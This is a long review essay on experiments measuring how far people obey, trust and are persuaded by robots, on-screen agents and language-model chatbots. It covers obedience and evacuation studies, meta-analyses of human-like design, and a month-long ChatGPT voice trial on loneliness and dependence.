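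In 2011, Wilma Bainbridge and colleagues published a study comparing how people responded to a humanoid robot in the room and on video. The robot asked participants to move books around. Most of its requests were ordinary, but one was to throw books in the bin. People readily greeted the robot and helped with the ordinary tasks in both conditions. They were more likely to throw the books away when the robot was in the room, and they also kept a greater distance from it.

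Ordinary requests are a poor test of presence, because people go along with them anyway. A strange request makes people hesitate, so the robot's presence can affect whether they comply. But the viewers may have hesitated because it is hard to see where a robot on a flat screen is pointing, and they might have thought they had misunderstood. Bainbridge's team added three-dimensional information to the video to make the gestures clearer, and the robot in the room kept its advantage. Viewers may still have had some doubt, since a person watching a distant robot point at a bin could wonder whether it knows what they are holding.

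Both groups saw a robot, so the experiment can't show what a body adds to a voice. *The Physical Presence of a Robot Tutor Increases Cognitive Learning Gains* tests this more directly. 100 people solved puzzles with no advice, with random advice, or with personalised advice from a voice, a robot on video or a robot in the room. Those with the robot in the room improved the most. The study measured how fast people solved the puzzles, so this group may have followed the advice more often or just paid closer attention to it.

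A robot's physical presence can also make people disclose less. In *Comparing a Computer Agent with a Humanoid Robot* (2007), Powers, Kiesler and colleagues had people answer health questions from an on-screen character or a robot. People disclosed least to a robot in the same room and remembered less of the conversation, perhaps because the robot's novelty distracted them. But in a 2008 study by the same group, people were more likely to choose a healthy snack after hearing health advice from a robot in the room than from a robot on video or an on-screen character. Social presence theory predicts both the lower disclosure and the greater compliance.

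In a study by Lebrun, Vonasch and colleagues (2024), a person or a robot, either on a screen or in the room, offered people a cookie alone or a cookie and two dollars. The extra money made people suspect a hidden downside, even when the person or robot was in the room. Still, *The benefit of being physically present*, a survey of 33 experiments, found that robots were generally more persuasive in the room than on a screen.

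Most of these encounters lasted minutes, but *Robots at Home* (Kidd and Breazeal, 2008) tested a robot over six weeks with 45 people trying to lose weight. A third of them received Autom, a small countertop robot with a moving head and eyes. Once or twice a day it made small talk, asked what the user had eaten and how much they had exercised, and gave advice. It also asked how well the two of them were working together, and if the answers got worse over several days, it changed its wording to repair the relationship. Another third received a touchscreen computer with the same software, and the rest a paper log.

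| | Robot | Computer | Paper log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average days of use | 50.6 | 36.2 | 26.7 |
| Average share of body weight lost | 2.2% | 2.0% | 2.4% |

People kept recording their diet for about 40% longer with the robot than with the computer, and felt a much closer alliance with it. They did not lose more weight. Kidd and Breazeal had predicted this because they thought six weeks was too short for longer use to affect weight. The robot therefore influenced a habit, but it is unknown whether that habit would eventually have led to more weight loss.

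The comparison also changed more than the body. The computer had no eyes and displayed its words in silence, whereas Autom spoke them aloud. A talking computer might have kept people going just as long. The published statistics imply that the figures for use cover only 33 of the 45 participants, and the robot's average is longer than the six-week study itself, so it may depend partly on when the researchers came to collect the machines. (Many people did not want to give theirs back.)

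### A robot that won't let people stop

In the 1960s the psychologist Stanley Milgram had an experimenter urge people to give a stranger what they believed were electric shocks, and many obeyed. Derek Cormier, James Young and colleagues at the University of Manitoba adapted the idea to a task that was merely boring. Participants renamed computer files by hand, changing ".jpg" to ".png", in batches that grew from ten files to thousands. The researchers told them three times that they could leave at any time.

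*Can robots be managers, too?* (Young and Cormier, World Economic Forum, 2014) describes an experiment in which half the participants took instructions from a 27-year-old actor in a lab coat and half from Nao, a 58-centimetre humanoid robot with a childlike voice. Anyone who tried to leave was prodded up to four times, starting with "Please continue. We need more data" and ending with "The experiment requires that you continue." Under the human, 86% of people kept going for the full 80 minutes, compared with 46% under the robot. Many argued with the robot or proposed compromises but then carried on, as did some who thought it might be broken.

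Those percentages correspond to 12 of 14 people and 6 of 13. With so few participants, the true rate of obedience to the robot could be anywhere from about 23% to 71%.

An operator in the next room controlled Nao's speech and gestures, using a mixture of prepared and improvised replies, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Study Suggests That You Will Obey Your Future Robot Boss*. Researchers call this a "Wizard of Oz" study, after the man behind the curtain in the film. Participants were told that the robot needed "thinking time", and a blinking light on its chest helped disguise the operator's delays.

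The Manitoba group then changed the robot's body. In Geiskkovitch, Seo and colleagues (2016), *Please Continue, We Need More Data*, obedience was 38% for a disc-shaped robot resembling a robot vacuum and 50% for a machine resembling a computer server. Neither differed significantly from Nao. The groups were small, so the study could easily have missed a moderate difference, but the results give no sign that a head and arms increased obedience. An on-screen character can also get people to do things they dislike. In a 2019 experiment by Schneeberger and colleagues, about 45% of participants completed all 18 embarrassing tasks, such as galloping like a horse, whether the instructions came from a virtual character or from a human on video chat.

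The file-renaming studies had no group that saw the same prods as plain text in a pop-up window. If 40% of people had obeyed the text prods, the robot would have added very little influence.

Polish researchers have since run two related experiments. In *Comparing obedience and efficiency in tedious task performance*, Maj, Grzyb and colleagues (2025) repeated the file task with Pepper, a larger humanoid robot. In *Obedience to robot. Humanoid robot as an experimenter in Milgram paradigm*, Grzyb, Maj and Doliński (2023) had a robot give the orders in a version of Milgram's procedure with ten shock buttons instead of thirty.

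| Task | Source | Obeyed the human | Obeyed the robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renaming files for 80 minutes | Cormier and colleagues | 86% | 46% |
| Renaming files | Maj and colleagues | 75% | 63% |
| Pressing all ten shock buttons | Grzyb and colleagues | 90% | 90% |

The tie in the last row is weak evidence that people obey robots as readily as humans. Science in Poland's *People will do harm when a robot tells them to* reports 20 people in each group, so the tie means two refused in each. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 21 points more obedience to the human to 21 points more to the robot. The experiment also stopped at the tenth button, which gave participants little opportunity to disobey.

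The number of people who stayed to the end also doesn't show how hard they worked. According to SWPS University, where the Polish team is based, people renamed an average of 355 files under the human, taking 23 seconds per file, and 224 under the robot Pepper, taking 82 seconds per file. At that rate, 224 files would take five hours, so a few people who had almost stopped working probably raised the average time per file. Even so, some participants who "obeyed" Pepper seem to have resisted by slowing down. In experiments by Haring and colleagues, military cadets spent about 28 minutes searching radar images for targets with a human coach and 8 to 11 minutes with a robot.

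### Following a robot that has already failed

Paul Robinette and colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology tested whether people would trust a robot in what looked like a fire (*In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?*, 2016). Each of 42 volunteers, mostly students, followed a robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" to a meeting room. A hidden researcher steered it, and for some volunteers it went into the wrong room first and circled there twice. While each volunteer was reading behind a closed door, the team filled the corridor with artificial smoke and an alarm went off. The robot, now lit up in red, pointed the volunteer to an exit at the back of the building, away from the signposted door they had come in by.

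*Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* reports that all 26 participants in the main experiment followed the robot, although half had seen it make a mistake minutes earlier. The other 16 people took part in exploratory tests of worse failures. Some followed the robot even after an experimenter had told them it had broken down. Only an obvious mistake during the emergency made people question it, and some still headed for a dark room with furniture blocking the way.

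People had some reason to follow the robot, because the corridor was smoky and a machine whose stated job was evacuation was pointing to another exit. Similarly, someone who knows that a satnav once chose a slow route may still trust it when the road ahead is flooded. The main experiment also had no group that saw a lit arrow instead of the robot, so it can't show that people trusted the robot more than they would have trusted a sign.

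People are more willing to abandon an unreliable robot in a computer simulation than in person. In *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations* (Robinette, Howard and Wagner, 2017), people had to escape from a virtual maze and chose whether to use a robot guide. According to Georgia Tech's account, people in simulations like this did not trust a robot that had already made mistakes. Further tests with 319 people in a simulated office found that a robot could regain trust by apologising, promising to do better or giving a reason to rely on it, but only if it did so when people next had to decide whether to trust it. An apology straight after the mistake did not restore trust.

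Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues (2020) simulated an evacuation in which a robot pointed one way and a crowd of animated people went the other. In *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation*, they report that participants were more likely to follow the robot when it explained its directions.

A robot's mistakes can also lower people's opinion of it without changing what they do. Salem, Lakatos and colleagues (2015), in *Would You Trust a (Faulty) Robot?*, invited 40 people to a house to have lunch with a friend, who turned out to be late. The friend's robot first showed them what it could do, and for half of them it drove the wrong way and misread their choices. It then asked them to throw away the friend's unopened letters, pour orange juice into a plant, pick up the friend's laptop, and log in with a password it supplied. People rated the faulty robot as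 less trustworthy but were about as likely to do what it asked. They cared more about whether they could undo the damage, which was possible with letters in a bin but not with orange juice in a plant pot.

### Whom were people obeying?

A sceptic can accept all these results and still deny that anyone trusted the robots. Volunteers at a university assume that someone responsible planned the session and that nothing terrible will happen. On this view, a person who pours juice into a plant is doing what the researchers evidently want, and the robot only relays their request.

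The participants' explanations give this some support. In *Towards Safe and Trustworthy Social Robots* (2015), Salem and colleagues sorted what people wrote about their decisions in the house. Eight of the 40 (20%) mentioned being in an experiment or said they wouldn't normally act that way. The true number is probably higher, because the researchers never asked about it directly. Some also saw the robot as an extension of its programmer. Twenty-six people (65%) said they were just following instructions, which Salem and colleagues call "autopilot mode", but they may have been deferring either to the robot or to the people who put it there. The Manitoba researchers likewise suspected that some participants had attributed the robot's authority to a person.

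People can also comply without trusting anyone. *More Than Trust* (Weerawardhana, Akintunde and colleagues, 2024) counts giving a thumbprint to an airport scanner as compliance, though a traveller may do it only to catch a plane.

The objection is strong against a bare total such as "26 out of 26 followed the robot". It is much weaker against a difference between randomly assigned groups, because both groups trusted the same university. People in Bainbridge's study had equal reason to please the researchers whether the robot was in the room or on video, yet they threw away the books more often when it was in the room. In Manitoba, people obeyed the human more than the robot in the same laboratory, so it mattered who was speaking. But the objection does offer a good explanation for why faults made no difference in Salem's house. If people were deferring to the researchers, they had no reason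 to care how well the robot drove.

Some researchers have tried to test robots on people who don't think they are in an experiment. In *A Matter of Height* (2025), participants did a computer task and were then told that the experiment was over. While they waited for their course credit, a robot rolled in with a tablet that invited them to answer up to 300 more questions. People agreed to answer more questions for a short robot than for a tall one. The invitation was in writing, so the difference came from the robot's body. Participants were still on the researchers' premises, but nobody had told them that the robot was part of the study.

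In 2016 a Harvard student, Serena Booth, put a robot outside a locked student residence, where it asked passers-by who hadn't signed up for an experiment to let it in. Zewe (2016) describes the experiment for the university's news service. Only 3 of 16 people on their own let the robot in, compared with 10 of 14 groups. When it carried cookies and posed as a delivery robot, 16 of 21 people on their own opened the door. This shows that people will let a robot through a locked door even when no researcher is visible, but not that robots have a special power, since a stranger holding a box of cookies might have done equally well. Similarly, when Agrawal and Williams stationed a robot as a guard at the exit of a building, about 60% of people complied, although they had no reason to think it had the right to give orders.

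Grzyb, Doliński and colleagues (2025) questioned whether scientific prestige explains obedience even when the authority is human. In *Doubting the power of prestige*, they studied obedience in Milgram's procedure without the usual justifications of science and a respected institution.

A further, practical reply to the sceptic is that robots outside the laboratory have institutions behind them too. A patient may take a tablet from a hospital robot because they trust the hospital, and if it is the wrong tablet, the harm is the same as if they had trusted the robot itself. The difference hardly matters to a hospital manager, but it matters a great deal to a designer who wants to know whether removing the robot's face would make patients check the label.

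### Gestures, rank and charm

Vijay Chidambaram and colleagues (2012) tested which parts of a robot's delivery persuade people. Their robot suggested which items would be most useful to someone stranded in a desert, and they varied its tone of voice and body language while keeping the advice the same. People followed more of the suggestions when the robot used gestures, gaze and closeness, and these bodily cues worked better than vocal ones.

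*Vid2Real HRI* (2024) seems to contradict this, but it made a different comparison. Its 385 participants watched online videos of a robot that needed help, and a spoken command raised their willingness to help more than body language did. Chidambaram's vocal cues were changes in tone, whereas a spoken command adds words. A robot that says "please open the door" is easier to help than one that only looks at the handle. The participants also only rated what they would do, without a robot in front of them.

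Robots can be less persuasive when they are given authority. Popular Science's *Do we trust robots enough to put them in charge?* describes a 2021 experiment in which Shane Saunderson and Goldie Nejat had the robot Pepper try to change 32 people's answers in tests of attention and memory. Pepper acted either as a helpful equal or as an authority that controlled rewards and penalties, and it was more persuasive as an equal. As an authority, it persuaded only around 25% of men and 45% of women. Saunderson suggests that the men felt their independence was threatened, but calls this idea speculative. Splitting the participants by sex also leaves very few people in each group.

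Findings conflict on how a robot's rank affects its influence. *Studying the Effects of Robot Intervention on School Shooters in Virtual Reality* (2025) reviews earlier work and lists one experiment in which people complied more with a robot that seemed to outrank the experimenter, and another in which the partner with authority had more influence, whether human or robot. Perhaps rank helps a robot assign tasks but makes it less able to change people's minds. An employee may accept the boss's decision about who works on Saturday but resent the boss correcting their arithmetic. None of these experiments tested both kinds of request, so this is a guess.

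The same review describes a study by Siegel and colleagues in which a robot asked visitors to a Boston science museum for donations. Men donated more often when the robot had a female-sounding voice, while the voice made no difference to women. This resembles the weak signs of opposite-sex persuasion in the avatar studies, but here people gave real money.

A robot's mistakes may have more consequences when the robot is engaging. In *Multilevel dynamics of the brain, hormones, mind, and behavior* (*Science Robotics*, July 2026), Topoglu, Krueger and colleagues had 50 people talk and make joint decisions with a robot called Pepper. The researchers explain in Fortune (2026) that Pepper sometimes gave sound advice and sometimes interrupted people or pushed illogical suggestions. It gestured, nodded and made eye contact with some participants, and stood still for others. Drexel University's *An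 Expressive Robot Has More to Lose When It Makes Mistakes* reports that people said they trusted both versions less after the errors, but the loss of trust had further consequences only for the expressive one. Levels of oxytocin, a hormone often associated with bonding, rose when the expressive robot broke social rules, which the researchers interpret as a sign of wariness.

This is hard to reconcile with the experiments in Salem's house and the smoky corridor, where earlier faults barely changed what people did. The kind of fault may explain the difference. Salem's robot drove badly and then asked for something unrelated to driving. Pepper made errors in the conversation and the advice itself, so people could use them to judge directly whether the advice was worth taking.

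### Children and groups of robots

In the 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch found that people would give an obviously wrong answer about the length of a line if everyone else in the room had just given it. Anna-Lisa Vollmer and colleagues (2018) repeated the test with small humanoid robots as the rest of the group. Adults went along with a group of humans who gave wrong answers, but not with the robots. Children aged seven to nine did go along with the robots. They got 87% of answers right on their own and 75% with the robots, and 74% of their wrong answers matched the robots' answer.

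The adults conformed to humans, which shows that the task could detect social pressure. The study didn't test children with a human group, so it can't show whether robots sway them as much as other children would. It separates the robots' influence from the researchers' better than the obedience studies do, because no robot told the children to do anything.

Adults may resist robots only when the right answer is obvious. In *If They Disagree, Will You Conform?* (2025), 17 students and researchers at Ghent University chose labels for pictures that represented human values, while two robots gave their own opinions. When both robots disagreed with them, participants changed their answer in about a quarter of cases. Some of those changes may have been sensible, since labelling a picture is a matter of judgement and a second opinion is useful. The experimenters had invited participants in person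 from their own building, which may also have made the participants unusually cooperative.

### When a language model supplies the words

Autom assembled its conversations from scripts, and the robots in Manitoba and at Georgia Tech had hidden operators. Language models can now supply a robot's words, but researchers have hardly begun to measure how this affects its influence. Heron and Lau (2026), in *Trust in Autonomous Human-Robot Collaboration*, note that researchers rarely study how trust forms when a robot is fully autonomous. In their in-person pilot, people worked through a multi-stage task with a mobile robot that had no operator and no script for recovering when a conversation went wrong.

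The closest study to a comparison of text, voice and robot is by Callie Kim, Christine Lee and Bilge Mutlu (2024), who gave people the same tasks with a language model in all three forms. The robot was good at building a connection and helping people think a decision through. It was worse at logical communication, made some people anxious and led them to expect more skilful body language than it had. The study looked at what people wanted from each form and did not measure how much each one changed their minds.

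Older studies probably overstate what their robots could have done alone, because a human operator can understand a mumbled objection, tell when somebody has finished speaking and improvise. A robot without an operator mishears people and answers at the wrong moment, just as the virtual counsellor interrupted people when they paused.

But the same studies may understate what a robot could do now. Participants in Manitoba gave Nao reasons for stopping, and it could do little except repeat its demand more firmly. If someone said that 600 files must be enough, a language model could explain why the system needs rare examples, suggest a short break and agree on a finishing time. In typed conversations, AI persuades largely by supplying claims. A body might make those claims more persuasive or distract people from them. There is reason to expect some distraction, because the people who were in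 the room with the robot forgot more of what it told them.

An operator usually knows which group a participant is in, and may unintentionally try harder with one group. A language model given the same instructions every time avoids that problem, but researchers lose control over the wording, so a difference in results between a robot and a speaker might come from what each one said. Researchers could reduce this problem by using the model for only part of the conversation, or by comparing the transcripts afterwards.

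The little evidence available suggests that whether people obey a robot does not depend much on whether they think a human is controlling it. Geiskkovitch and colleagues compared a robot that participants believed was autonomous with one they believed a person was controlling. They found no effect on obedience, although participants protested less when they believed the robot was autonomous.

Mistakes could matter more when a robot speaks through a language model. In the operator studies, researchers chose faults that were easy to see, such as driving in circles or entering the wrong room, so people who followed the robot anyway had at least been warned. A robot with a language model can move perfectly while giving fluent, confident and wrong advice about a dose of medicine, leaving the listener with no such warning.

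## What meta-analyses find when the experiments are pooled

Most experiments on voices, faces and robots were too small to give a firm answer on their own, so meta-analyses combine the results of many studies into one average. Together, the meta-analyses suggest that human-like cues improve what people think of a machine. They are much less clear about whether the cues change what people do, and they contain little evidence on modern synthetic speech.

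### How pooling works

Suppose a study of 40 people finds that adding a face raises compliance by 0.5 standard deviations, and a study of 400 people finds a rise of 0.1. The simple average is 0.3, but the larger study deserves more weight because chance affects it less. Researchers usually weight each result by one divided by its variance, which for two equal groups is about 4 divided by the number of people. The weights here are 10 and 100, so

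average = (10 × 0.5 + 100 × 0.1) ÷ 110 = 0.14.

This assumes that both studies measured the same effect. If one used a cartoon and the other a photograph, the true effects may differ, which statisticians call heterogeneity. A random-effects analysis allows for it by adding the variance between true effects to each study's own variance. If that extra variance is 0.04, the weights become about 7 and 20, and the average rises to 0.21. Small studies therefore count for more when results vary a lot. The average becomes less informative, because a cue that helps in some settings and hurts in others can have an average effect of zero. The usual measure of heterogeneity, I², is the percentage of the variation between results that chance doesn't explain.

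Publication bias arises when striking results are more likely to be published. Suppose a voice has a true effect of 0.2, and many teams each test it on two groups of 25 people. A team's result is statistically significant only if the measured effect exceeds about 0.57, which happens roughly one time in ten. If journals publish only those results, the published average will be at least about three times the true effect, and pooling more of the published studies won't correct it. One warning sign is that small studies report larger effects than big ones.

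### Human-like faces, voices and designs

In one of the newest and broadest analyses, *Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions*, Zhou and colleagues (2025) reviewed 162 studies to compare how people respond to artificial agents and to other humans. People thought less of the agents as social beings and showed less moral concern for them. But the published version, *A systematic review and meta-analysis of psychological and behavioural responses*, found that people disclosed about as much to agents as to humans, and their behaviour showed about as much trust.

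If people already act as trustingly towards a machine as towards a person, a more human voice may do little to increase trust. The lower moral concern also suggests that people feel less need to spare a machine's feelings than the original "computers are social actors" theory implied. However, neither result comes from comparing voice with text.

*Understanding anthropomorphism in service provision* (Blut, Wang and colleagues, 2021) pooled 108 samples, totalling 11,053 people, from research on service robots and chatbots. It examined how people's sense that a machine was human-like correlated with their other opinions of it. A correlation of 0 means no relationship, and 1 means a perfect one.

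| Outcome | Results pooled | Average correlation | Range covering about 80% of settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liking | 27 | 0.53 | 0.35 to 0.72 |
| Satisfaction | 19 | 0.41 | 0.31 to 0.51 |
| Intention to use | 30 | 0.35 | 0.23 to 0.48 |
| Trust | 24 | 0.19 | −0.40 to 0.78 |

The range for trust is so wide that the average is a poor guide to any particular product. In some settings, people trusted the more human-like machine much less. The average is also fragile. It was 0.35 before weighting and 0.17 after larger samples were given more weight (the table's figure also corrects for imprecise questionnaires). By Blut and colleagues' test, 23 missing studies with null results would be enough to make the relationship barely significant. Their rule of thumb counts a finding as robust only if that would take more than 130 such studies.

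These outcomes are all opinions or intentions. As in Chen's survey of voice assistant users, nobody randomly assigned how human a machine seemed, so cause and effect could run either way. The review *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems* describes a similar problem in five studies of human-like qualities. In one, existing users of virtual assistants who saw their assistant as more human-like trusted its integrity more. The other four were experiments that varied human-like qualities, and their results were mixed. Several found no effect on trust, or an effect only under certain conditions.

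Blut and colleagues' results also roughly test two theories. Human-likeness had a linear relationship with intention to use, with no sign of an uncanny valley, and had no overall link with negative feelings. However, robots such as Pepper look nothing like a real person, so few of the studies may have used robots human-like enough to produce the effect. People who wanted more contact with human staff were no more likely to see a machine as human-like. This does not support the three-factor theory's prediction about lonely users, although wanting contact with staff is different from being lonely.

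Blut and colleagues had only eight results on voice, from 693 people. A robot's voice correlated at 0.33 with how human-like people found it, and human-likeness correlated at 0.19 with trust. If a voice affects trust only by making a machine seem more human, the expected correlation between voice and trust is 0.33 × 0.19 = 0.06, or an effect size of about 0.13. The same calculation for intention to use gives about 0.23. Both figures are only a guide to the likely scale, because the calculation treats the correlations as cause and effect.

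Other reviews point in the same direction but don't establish how large the effect is. *Age and generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust in large language models* cites several experiments in which adding a voice to text increased anthropomorphism and trust. *How do voice acoustics affect the perceived trustworthiness of a speaker?*, a systematic review, describes research linking trustworthiness to agents that adapt their voice to sound more like the user's. Both reviews mainly cover how people perceive the speaker.

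The evidence on faces is older but better isolates the effect of a face. Yee, Bailenson and Rickertsen (2007), in *A meta-analysis of the impact of the inclusion and realism*, surveyed 46 studies that compared interfaces with and without a visible character, and pooled 25 of them. Adding a face explained about 2.5% of the variance in results. The researchers called this quite small, but if the groups were equal in size, it corresponds to an effect size of about 0.32, above the conventional "small" effect of 0.2. Making the face behave more realistically had less effect than adding it. This fits Lombard and Xu's view that a face alone is enough to make a machine seem like a social being.

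In a 2021 meta-analysis in *Science Robotics*, Eileen Roesler, Dietrich Manzey and Linda Onnasch pooled 78 studies of human-like robot design, with about 6,000 participants. The average effect was positive and medium-sized, but most of the studies measured how people perceived the robot. Human-like design did not improve perceived safety, empathy or task performance.

Gelbrich, Roschk and colleagues (2025) criticise earlier meta-analyses of automated agents for lacking a human benchmark. Giving a chatbot a name may improve customers' responses, for example, but customers also respond better to human staff who give their names. The comparison matters to a company choosing between chatbots and staff, but less to the question of whether human-like cues increase a machine's influence, because a name can help a chatbot even if it also helps human staff.

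### Robots in the room and on screens

In *Virtually the Same or Realistically Different?* (2025), Esterwood, Guan and colleagues pooled experiments comparing a robot in the room with a similar robot on a screen or in virtual reality. They found no significant difference in how human-like the robot seemed, how socially present it felt or how much people engaged with it. They concluded that researchers can often use virtual robots instead of real ones.

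The lack of a significant difference doesn't show that the two kinds of robot have the same effect. For social presence, the average correlation was −0.12 (95% confidence interval −0.41 to 0.16), where a minus sign apparently favours the robot in the room. Converted to effect sizes, the interval runs from a large advantage for the robot in the room (about 0.9) to a modest disadvantage (about 0.3). The nine studies had only 376 people in total, and their results were inconsistent (I² = 79%). For robots on ordinary screens, without virtual reality, the correlation was −0.25, and the interval only just included zero.

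Esterwood and colleagues did not pool compliance or persuasion. *The benefit of being physically present*, the survey that found robots more persuasive in the room, counted how many results from its 33 experiments pointed in each direction and did not calculate an average effect. That method gives a tiny advantage in a study of 20 people the same weight as a large one in a study of 500. The survey also found no difference in how people responded to robots and animated characters when both were on a screen, so a robot's advantage seems to come from being nearby.

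The Michigan researchers who did the 2025 analysis wrote about the subject again in *Science Robotics* in 2026. One of them, Lionel Robert, suggests that physical presence may not matter for persuasive communication, but adds, "We really do not know yet" (Hindi, 2026, *Do robots need bodies?*).

### Persuasion by language models

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled experiments that directly compared persuasion by language models and by humans. It covered seven studies, with 17,422 participants and 12 separate results. Seven of the results came from single written messages, five from typed conversations and none from speech. The meta-analysis recorded details such as the topic, the length of the text and whether the model personalised its message, but had no category for the channel, such as text or speech.

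The average difference between models and humans was 0.02 standard deviations in favour of the models, with a confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.09, so the models persuaded people about as well as humans did on average. The results varied more than chance alone would explain (I² was 76%). If the 12 results had roughly equal weight, the published figures imply that true differences mostly ranged from about 0.2 in favour of humans to 0.2 in favour of AI.

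Hölbling and colleagues tried to explain this variation using the AI model, the topic and whether the exchange was interactive. Together these factors seemed to explain 82% of it, and the estimated effect was much larger for conversations than for single messages. But the researchers estimated six numbers from 12 results, so the close fit could be due to chance, as they acknowledge. None of the factors was significant when they tested it alone.

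The two checks for publication bias disagreed. One found a significant sign that small studies had unusual results, while the other found no sign of missing studies. With only 12 results, neither check is reliable. The search ended in May 2025, so the average leaves out newer experiments, such as the one in which AI out-persuaded elite debaters, and is a poor guide to current models even in text.

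### Are effects on behaviour smaller?

Several of the analyses allow a comparison between what people said about a machine and what they did.

| Analysis | Comparison | Ratings | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yee and colleagues | Face or no face | Larger effect | Smaller effect |
| Roesler and colleagues | More or less human-like robot | Mostly positive | No gain in task performance |
| Zhou and colleagues | Machine or human partner | Lower social ratings for machines | Similar trust, disclosure and performance |
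| *The benefit of being physically present* | Robot in the room or on a screen | Better in the room | More persuasion and better performance in the room |
| Esterwood and colleagues | Robot in the room or a virtual one | No significant difference in engagement | No significant difference in engagement |

Faces and human-like design affect ratings more than behaviour, but this pattern does not hold for physical presence. Esterwood and colleagues cite another analysis, by Roesler's team, in which a physical body improved objective measures but not people's ratings. A robot's presence may therefore affect what people do.

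Part of the gap may come from how the outcomes are measured. A questionnaire usually averages several answers, while a behavioural test may record a single choice, which depends more on chance. If half the variance in a behavioural measure is noise, a true effect of 0.4 will appear as 0.4 × √0.5 = 0.28. Ratings also make it easier for participants to guess what the researchers hope to find.

"Behaviour" in these analyses often means memory or task performance rather than influence. A face might distract people from a message and still make them more willing to follow it. In the earlier robot studies, people remembered less of what a robot in the room told them but were more likely to choose a healthy snack after its advice. Averaging the two outcomes would hide both effects.

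Direct evidence on influence is scarcer. Only one of the 12 results in Hölbling and colleagues' analysis concerned behaviour, and it came from 708 of the 17,422 participants. Qin and colleagues (2025) found that good communication skills in health chatbots improved users' evaluations and psychological outcomes, but too few studies had measured actual health. Tao, Liu and colleagues pooled a decade of research on the realism of avatars' appearance in *Impact of virtual avatar appearance realism on perceptual interaction experience*, but their outcome was users' perceived experience. Better ratings don't establish that behaviour or health changed. Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn cite an immersive experiment in which giving an agent a body increased its social presence but did not reliably change people's snack choices.

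### Applying old experiments to current systems

Publication bias among small studies probably makes the pooled effects too large. The studies in Esterwood and colleagues' analysis averaged 41 to 63 people, depending on the outcome. But Blut and colleagues found a stronger link between human-likeness and intention to use in unpublished studies (0.57) than in published ones (0.31), although only six of the 30 results were unpublished.

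Most of the experiments also lasted a single session. The averages overstate a talking machine's effect on daily users if people respond to it because it is new, but understate the effect if influence grows as people get to know an assistant. Blut and colleagues found stronger links between human-likeness and intention to use in later studies, whereas fading novelty would predict weaker ones. However, the machines were improving over the same years, so better design could have outweighed any loss of novelty.

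Student participants could bias the results either way. Students taking part for course credit may be unusually willing to do what a researcher's robot asks, which would exaggerate compliance. But the link between human-likeness and intention to use was weaker in student samples (0.28) than in others (0.37), although the difference was not statistically significant. Older people might also respond differently from the participants in Esterwood and colleagues' analysis, whose average age was about 30.

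The averages are probably too low for today's voices, because many machines in studies from before 2023 spoke in flat or halting voices. Schroeder and Epley found that a voice without natural variation did not make a script seem more human. A study that used a recorded actor avoids this problem, but it doesn't show the effect of an assistant that reacts to the user's tone.

Text has improved too, so voice's advantage over it has not necessarily grown. Older chatbots often gave short, scripted replies, whereas a current model can produce dozens of relevant claims in a few minutes of typing. If better writing has increased influence more than better voices have, voice's advantage may have shrunk even as talking machines became more persuasive.

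## Trials and surveys of use over weeks and months

Attachment and dependence take time to develop, so ratings from a first session don't capture them. Developers call an unhealthy form of either "emotional reliance". Two people might both rate a voice assistant six out of seven on their first evening with it. A month later, one might use it to set alarms, while the other tells it about every quarrel with her sister before she speaks to her sister. Habituation, in which a response fades as its cause becomes familiar, also appears only with repeated use.

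A single session can also exaggerate an effect. In two experiments in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, people typed for five minutes about an emotional experience, either to an AI or to a stranger. Asked immediately afterwards, 70.1% of those who had talked to the AI said they would choose an AI next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a person. Yaoxi Shi and colleagues acknowledge that these answers may reflect a recent impression instead of a lasting change. To check, they used data from a month-long trial that the MIT Media Lab had run with OpenAI.

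### Four weeks of typing or talking to ChatGPT

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the main results of that trial, which 981 people completed. They come from more than 300,000 messages. Neither the channel people used nor the type of conversation had a significant effect on loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence or problematic use.

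Each participant received a ChatGPT account and $100 for using it at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned people to text, a "neutral" voice or an "engaging" voice. Both voice groups used ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode, with written instructions that made it more distant and professional than usual for the neutral group and warmer for the engaging group. Both groups used the same two voices, one male-sounding and one female-sounding, so the comparison between the groups reflects the assistant's manner and wording as well as its sound.

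The researchers also randomly assigned the type of conversation. Some people received personal prompts, such as "Help me reflect on my most treasured memory", some received practical prompts on topics such as budgeting, and the rest talked about whatever they liked. This made nine groups of about 109 people each.

| Outcome | What a high score means | Scale | First measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | Feeling more isolated | 1 to 4 | Before the trial |
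| Socialisation | More contact with family and friends | 0 to 5 | Before the trial |
| Emotional dependence | Greater emotional need for the chatbot | 1 to 5 | After the first week |
| Problematic use | More compulsive or unhealthy use | 1 to 5 | After the first week |

The first measurement of dependence and problematic use came late, which is a weakness. If a voice made people dependent within days, that effect would already have raised their first scores, and an analysis of later changes would miss it.

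With about 327 people per channel, the trial had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of roughly 0.22 standard deviations between two channels, or a somewhat smaller one after adjusting for people's first scores. It is therefore good evidence against a large average effect, but only for light use. The trial required at least 140 minutes of use over the month, and most people aimed for little more than that, whereas someone who talks to an assistant for an hour every night would pass 140 minutes on the third night.

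Dropout is a more serious concern, because only 39% of the 2,539 recruits finished. Random assignment makes groups similar at the start, but they may not stay similar if different kinds of people leave each one. People may have quit because they disliked the voice or because they were uneasy about how much they liked it. The voice groups could also type to ChatGPT, which would have made them more like the text group.

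Participants as a whole ended the month less lonely but also socialising less. The trial had no group that went without a chatbot, so ChatGPT may not have caused these changes.

### An advantage for voice that disappeared

The first version of the study, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, published in March 2025, had a different message. Jason Phang and colleagues summarised its findings in OpenAI's companion report, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*. Among people who had used ChatGPT for the same length of time, those with either voice were less lonely and less dependent, and had less problematic use, than those with text. The advantage shrank as use increased, especially with the neutral voice. Heavy users of the neutral voice socialised less and had more problematic use than people who typed for as long.

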